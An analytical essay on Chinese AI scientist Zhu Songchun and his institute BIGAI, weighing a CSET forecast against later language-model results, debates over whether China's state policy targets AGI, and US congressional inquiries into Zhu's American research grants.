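In January 2025 Hannas and colleagues warned that American and European companies had bet too heavily on language models and might struggle to change course if the bet failed. China was funding several approaches at once, and they wrote that this difference "may give China an advantage in the race". They compared this to solar panels, where state planning helped China reach at least 75% of world production. The comparison is too favorable to the alternatives to language models, because solar panels already worked when China decided to invest in them and the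 task was to make them better and cheaper, whereas nobody had shown that Zhu's route leads to AGI. Their example of a past success for brain-inspired AI, the Go-playing program AlphaGo, came from DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, so it is little evidence for Chinese state direction.

The warning rested on a technical judgement that has held up poorly. Hannas and colleagues wrote that language models had no explicit mechanism for reasoning, and that developers' methods for improving them did not make up for the lack of a core "reasoning engine". They thought the resulting systems might be good enough for cover letters and travel itineraries but were "a far cry" from general AI. In October 2026, as Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse*, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain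 puzzles. The proof came with a version that a computer can check line by line. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

A system that does this can reason, at least in mathematics, whether or not any part of it should be called a "reasoning engine". Zhu's objection that language models lack mathematical reasoning therefore fails, as does CSET's. The result does not prove that predicting the next word is enough alone, since developers now also train their models to work through long problems. But they achieved it by building on language models, which Zhu had called a dead end.

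China's position does not fit the forecast either. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) ranks Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first among models whose trained parameters anyone can download. China's strongest systems are large models, and it competes with the United States mainly by the method that Hannas and colleagues expected it to hedge against. Strictly speaking, their forecast is still untested, because it was about what would happen if language models stalled, and they have not. Funding other approaches may still be sensible, but the case for it can no longer rest on the claim that language models cannot reason.

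Much of Zhu's theory concerns questions that a mathematical proof doesn't address. People chose the conjecture and a computer could check the answer, whereas Zhu wants an agent that enters an unfamiliar home, notices what needs doing and does it without causing harm. Success in mathematics is weak evidence that a language model could do this, and no evidence about whether built-in values are safer than fine-tuning. Zhu's side has not settled these questions either. In the Wuhan institute's account, BIGAI's simulated child had "grown" from three to six years old by 2025 and could negotiate for better outcomes, but the feature does not compare it with an agent based on a language model.

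At the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing in March 2025, Zhu said that his relationship with large models was one of "symbiosis", not opposition, in Peng's translation for Recode China AI. He compared them to the human subconscious, providing perception and memory, and said he wanted to build the architecture for thinking and deciding on top of them. On that view, better language models would help his own work.

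Zhu was much less conciliatory in a July 2026 lecture at the World AI Conference, where he called a large language model essentially a statistical pattern-matching tool without real understanding, reasoning or grasp of causes. He said business had promoted three misjudgements to attract investment: that large models amount to AGI, that AGI will emerge if developers keep adding data and computing power, and that AI may wipe out humanity. He argued that intelligence comes from an inner system of values that drives exploration. His criticism is consistent with the "symbiosis" remark if the subconscious does no reasoning, but the proofs that followed in October make that division of labour hard to defend.

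In *朱松纯：中国AI产业，不要被“马斯克信仰”带偏*, 晓静 (2026) wrote for Tencent Technology that before this lecture Zhu had been almost entirely absent from the conference since his last appearance in 2019, while large models and the belief in scale dominated its main stage. Hannas and colleagues had written that his influence "extends well past his Beijing circle of colleagues", again citing the 2023 profile. But the companies on that stage had built their businesses on the models he was criticising, however well officials received his ideas.

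## How far BIGAI's work is state policy: proposals, official plans and funding records

In March 2023 Zhu proposed to the CPPCC, the advisory body he had recently joined, that China give AGI the same status as "two bombs, one satellite". Those state programs produced nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite between the 1950s and 1970s. State approval would have made BIGAI's mission a national project.

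### One delegate's proposal

In the Chinese report that ChinaTalk translated, Zhu called AGI the "strategic high ground" of technological competition for the next ten to twenty years. He expected it to disrupt military affairs, industry, social governance and "cognitive confrontation" (roughly, contests over what people believe). He pointed to the billions Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and to more than $2 billion that, he said, the United States had put into university laboratories working on AGI. He proposed that the state plan clusters of research, industry and investment funds, all under domestic control.

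American politicians have treated these remarks as a statement of Chinese intentions. In January 2024 the Republican chairs of two House committees wrote that Zhu had called the AI race equivalent "in military importance" to the race for the atomic bomb, according to an excerpt published by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024). They appear to have had the CPPCC proposal in mind, but in ChinaTalk's milder translation Zhu says that AGI's influence is equivalent to the "atomic bomb" in the field of information technology. The chairs had some basis for mentioning the military, since Zhu listed it among the fields AGI would change, but they turned a comparison about influence into one about weapons. They also wrote that Zhu predicted China would "become the winner" if it reached AGI first, whereas ChinaTalk's translation has "ace in the hole", which implies an advantage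 but not a certain win.

The strategic reading also fits CSET's broader view that China has a "state-sponsored pursuit of AGI". On that view, Zhu, the head of a state-backed institute, was urging the state to do more of what it already wanted. ChinaTalk instead presented his proposal as one of several pitches. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, wanted a Chinese equivalent of the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI. Liu Qingfeng, president of the voice-recognition company iFlytek, wanted a public computing platform built on Chinese hardware and software. Kou Gang, a professor of big data, wanted a national network for sharing computing power. Zhou and Liu, like Zhu, were asking the government to support the kind of work their own organisations did.

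ChinaTalk's reading fits the CPPCC better, since company founders and professors can sit on it without holding government office. The proposals' texts are not public, as ChinaTalk noted the following year, so outsiders depend on what the Chinese press chooses to report. A proposal becomes policy only if a body with the power to act takes it up. Zhu's words also suggest that he did not think he was describing settled policy. "I hope to attract the attention of the country," he said, after warning that the gap with the United States might widen.

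At the March 2024 session, Zhang Yunquan, a computing researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also invoked the bomb program. He asked the state to form teams in the manner of "two bombs, one satellite" to concentrate China's scarce computing power on very large models, the approach Zhu was urging the country not to follow. The phrase seems to be a customary way of asking for a lot of money and central coordination.

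No official reply to Zhu's proposal appears in ChinaTalk's coverage or in the analyses of Chinese AI policy by Johnson and Heide. Less than two months after the proposal, the Politburo, a body of 24 senior Party, state and military officials, said that China should attach importance to developing general AI. According to Heide, this was the first Politburo meeting readout to promote it. Zhu may have had some influence, but ChatGPT, released a few months earlier, had led many others to ask for the same thing. The Politburo also called for an "innovation ecosystem" and attention to risk, which falls well short of a crash program. ChinaTalk found that by the 2024 session most delegates saw AGI as a distant goal. In Yuan's January 2025 interview, Zhu was still trying to persuade Chinese AI developers to take a different course from the Americans.

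### The dispute over national policy

To argue that policy changed, Heide cites the Politburo statement and two documents that Beijing's city government issued in the following weeks. He writes that national plans had rarely mentioned general AI systems before then. The city promised developers subsidised computing power, access to more data, and research on algorithms. It called the need for computing power "urgent" and planned to draw on nearby provinces to meet it.

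This support was mostly for large models. Heide concludes that policymakers were moving towards the methods of Western companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind, nearly the opposite of what Zhu had recommended. The documents do include BIGAI's kind of work, as Johnson notes that the new paths the city wanted to explore included embodied and brain-inspired systems. But none of Heide's evidence is specific to BIGAI.

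Johnson makes the much stronger claim that since 2017 AGI has gone from an implicit aim of the Party to an explicit one. His best evidence comes from local governments. Besides Beijing's 2023 measures, he cites Anhui province's three-year plan for general AI and an April 2025 notice in which Shanghai divided the subject into embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence. These are official programs with the disputed Chinese term in their titles. But some of the activity he describes sounds like ordinary industrial promotion. Anhui and Inner Mongolia held competitions for *applications* of general AI, and the Inner Mongolian one drew more than 120 enterprises. Companies can't yet apply a machine that matches human ability, because none exists, so "general-purpose AI" is probably the better translation there.

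The case is weaker for the central government. Johnson quotes a phrase in the 2017 national AI plan that refers to mathematical models and theory and contains the Chinese term for AGI, but he later writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term. He also says Xi Jinping did not use it in a 2018 speech to the Politburo, though he calls the speech a blueprint that "presupposed AGI ambitions". At a meeting in June 2025, the industry ministry called for "general large models" alongside models for particular industries. Johnson takes this as a sign that AGI had entered national industrial strategy, but Chinese companies already sell general large models.

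The most important document Johnson cites is the State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025, because it comes from the central government and sets goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035. The passages he quotes from it concern AI agents, scientific models and the use of AI in companies and public services. None of them contains the term for AGI, and Johnson himself calls some of these capabilities "AGI-adjacent". He also cites the head of Alibaba, who called AGI a certainty, as a sign of what the Party-state now believes, though the remark is better evidence of Alibaba's own views.

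The "flagship hub" label comes from a photo caption, and Johnson's only other discussion of BIGAI takes up most of one paragraph, which presents it as an early example of Beijing's support for AGI. He gives no budget for the institute and does not compare it with others, so "flagship" is his own judgement. Even if he is right about the Party's priorities, the programs he describes focus mainly on large models, so their growth would not by itself raise the standing of an institute that took a different approach.

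In September 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke took the opposing side in The Wire China, a magazine about Chinese business. They argued that the race to AGI was between American companies, which used fear of Chinese AGI to resist regulation. They wrote that China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority or target, and that there was no sign of major investment in anything like the Manhattan Project. The leadership's 2024 reform plan and the AI+ policy aimed instead at economic growth through the wide use of AI.

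Zhu had asked for something like the Manhattan Project, and if Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are right about investment, he did not get it. But they don't discuss BIGAI or Beijing's city programs, and a government can fund AGI research without racing to achieve it. They also report that most of China's influential policy advisers consider current AI methods promising but probably not enough to reach AGI. Zhu thinks so too, and sees this as a reason to fund another route.

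CSET discussed this last possibility in a reply to opinion articles by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the retired general Jack Shanahan. Both had praised China for applying AI throughout society while American companies focused on AGI. CSET agreed about the American companies but argued that China does both at once, and repeated its point that China backs several routes to AGI. As evidence, it named scientists who think embodied AI is the most likely route. This makes it plausible that officials hear such advice, but to show that there is a state-sponsored program, CSET would need to cite plans and budgets that followed from the advice.

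The new Five-Year Plan, published in 2026 after both essays, does not settle the matter because its wording raises the same translation problem. If the wording means AGI, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's claim that China's leaders had set no such target is out of date. If it means general-purpose AI, the plan adds little to the Politburo's 2023 statement. The title of a 2026 Brookings commentary, *China is running multiple AI races*, is probably a better description than either "racing to AGI" or "not racing". Chinese governments clearly support research that they call general AI, and BIGAI receives some of that support. Johnson has not shown that the central government has made human-level AI its top priority, let alone that it expects BIGAI to deliver it.

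### The American grants

In November 2023 Newsweek published an investigation into Zhu's years in the United States. According to a summary by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, it found that the federal government had awarded at least $30 million in grants for research led by Zhu. Newsweek alleged that the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, and the Defense Department kept paying while he built a second career in China. It also alleged that he had set up a "parallel institute" near Wuhan, taken a post at a Beijing university that mainly supports military research, and joined a Party "talent plan" whose members have the task of transferring knowledge to China.

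Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, gave more detail in *Terminating AI Funding to Our Adversaries*, a column from about April 2024. She writes that Zhu founded a robotics and information technology institute in his hometown in 2004, joined the Thousand Talents Plan in 2010 and became an adviser to the Beijing Institute of Technology. The plan was a Chinese program for recruiting scientists who worked abroad. Ernst says it steals innovation, but that is an allegation about the program, not evidence of what Zhu did as a member. She also notes that he now works with an AI institute in Wuhan, the city with the virology laboratory that some people blame for COVID-19, though the laboratory has no bearing on AI research.

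Accounts of the $30 million differ. The committee wrote of grants "led by" Zhu, but The Washington Times (2024) reported that he had "collected" about that sum, which sounds like personal income. Research grants usually go to a university and pay for students, staff and equipment. *Republicans Launch Research Security Probe into Former UCLA Scientist* (McKenzie, 2024) reports that the Defense Department told Newsweek the grants involved many researchers. The total therefore measures the size of the projects he led over about two decades.

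Ernst lists the funders since 2001 as the army, the navy, the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Some of the work had openly military purposes. Two navy grants from 2021, together worth about $1.2 million, were for more autonomous robots and for "cognitive robot platforms" for intelligence and surveillance. Even a project funded by the National Science Foundation listed defence among its possible applications.

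Those two grants attracted special attention because the navy awarded them the year after Zhu moved to Beijing. They make up about 4% of the $30 million. Ernst calls Zhu their principal investigator, the scientist formally in charge, whereas the House committee says the money went to a project "once led by" him. If Zhu was still in charge, the navy was paying for military research under the director of a Chinese state-backed institute, but if a UCLA colleague had taken over, it was still funding an American laboratory whose head had left. The award documents and the university's records of who ran the project should show which it was.

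### The congressional inquiry

The House Select Committee and the House Energy and Commerce Committee announced their inquiry on 17 January 2024. They wrote to UCLA, the National Science Foundation and the Defense Department. According to McKenzie, they asked for extensive information about Zhu's research and grants, and for each body's rules on oversight and conflicts of interest. They also asked for details of other researchers at UCLA, or with funding from the two agencies, who lived in China or had ties to the Communist Party. This last request could have covered many people who had done nothing unusual.

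UCLA did not answer The Washington Times, and the Defense Department declined to answer the paper's questions because it responds directly to members of Congress. Either may still have sent the committees what they asked for. The National Science Foundation confirmed it had the letter. Its head of research security, Rebecca Keiser, said the agency could now identify memberships of talent programs that researchers had not disclosed, but did not say whether Zhu had disclosed his. The foundation had earlier told Newsweek that it learned of risks from his foreign affiliations "near the end range" of his funding. Neither the committee's announcement nor these two news reports include a response from Zhu.

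The committee chairs wrote that agencies had ignored "several concerning signs", and gave the talent program as an example. They did not accuse Zhu of a crime in their announcement. McKenzie notes that concern in Congress about such programs began to build in 2019, nine years after Zhu is said to have joined one, and that a law barring agencies from funding members of "malign" programs took effect only in August 2024. Whether anyone broke the rules depends on what Zhu had to disclose at the time of each grant and what he did disclose. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Why Is US Funding Research to Help China* (2024) nevertheless cited the case, along with a government watchdog's report, within two weeks of the announcement as proof that research vetting was broken.

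The committees do not appear to have published any findings about Zhu. Mike Gallagher, who chaired the Select Committee, resigned from the House in April 2024. That month Newsweek reported that Ernst wanted a wider version of an audit that the Pentagon's inspector general was already conducting. The audit covered money that had reached Chinese laboratories between 2014 and 2023, or had paid for foreign experiments to make dangerous pathogens more potent. A grant spent at UCLA would fall outside it unless some of the money had gone on to China.

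Later evidence supports the complaint about vetting, though not the allegations about Zhu. C4ISRNET's *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (2026) describes a May 2025 inspector general's report, which found that the Pentagon had two people overseeing some 27,000 academic awards and had left researchers' disclosures unchecked. About 80% of the air force transactions in the report's sample lacked documents that might have revealed a conflict. DARPA, one of Zhu's funders, admitted it had not made the required annual checks for membership of banned talent programs. With so little checking, officials could have missed either a problem in Zhu's case or the paperwork that would clear him.

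In September 2025 the House Select Committee on China counted more than 1,400 publications from Pentagon-funded projects with Chinese partners, according to its *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025). C4ISRNET found mistakes in that report, which the committee had prepared partly with AI tools. In one case the committee mistook a Chinese paper that only cited US military-funded work for a Pentagon project. The Pentagon has since ordered a year-long "damage assessment" of selected research, including cases the committee raised. In October 2026 the committee's current chairman, John Moolenaar, asked the Pentagon to extend its funding restrictions to 58 more Chinese universities and 62 laboratories, according to AsiaOne's *Lawmaker calls for US research funding curbs on more Chinese schools* (2026).

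### From UCLA to BIGAI

It is easier to show that researchers moved to BIGAI than that research results did. Ernst writes that six of the seven investigators on a 2020 robotics study, funded by DARPA and the navy, now work at BIGAI. The Washington Times, citing CSET's 2023 profile, reports that many of the institute's foreign-trained recruits came from Zhu's team at UCLA, and that other UCLA researchers continued to write papers with BIGAI. American money helped train some of these scientists, and BIGAI benefits from their skills whether or not every grant followed the rules.

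It's harder to say whether BIGAI uses anything that the Pentagon paid for. A grant record lists the funder, the university, the purpose and the dates. To trace a result to Beijing, investigators would have to find the same code, data or design in a BIGAI system, and neither Ernst nor the House committee describes such a match. Much of this research was also meant for publication, and BIGAI could read whatever was published. CSET's *Pentagon Faces Questions for Funding Top Chinese AI Scientist* quotes a similar point that Hannas made to Newsweek. He said that China takes what it needs from abroad to fill gaps in its own research, and that "we don't embargo basic science in any field". Ernst suggests that the most tangible product of Zhu's American work may be a robot that folds laundry, but concedes that the work's impact is difficult to measure.

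Zhu's American grants show why funding alone is a poor guide to who sets a scientist's agenda. The Pentagon paid for his work because it wanted better robots and surveillance, while Zhu was pursuing his theory of the mind. The grants are not evidence that the Chinese state directs his research at BIGAI, but Beijing has more leverage than the Pentagon had, since Chinese authorities helped found the institute and approved its national laboratory. To learn whether they use that leverage, analysts would need BIGAI's budget and contracts, or an example of officials changing what its scientists work on.
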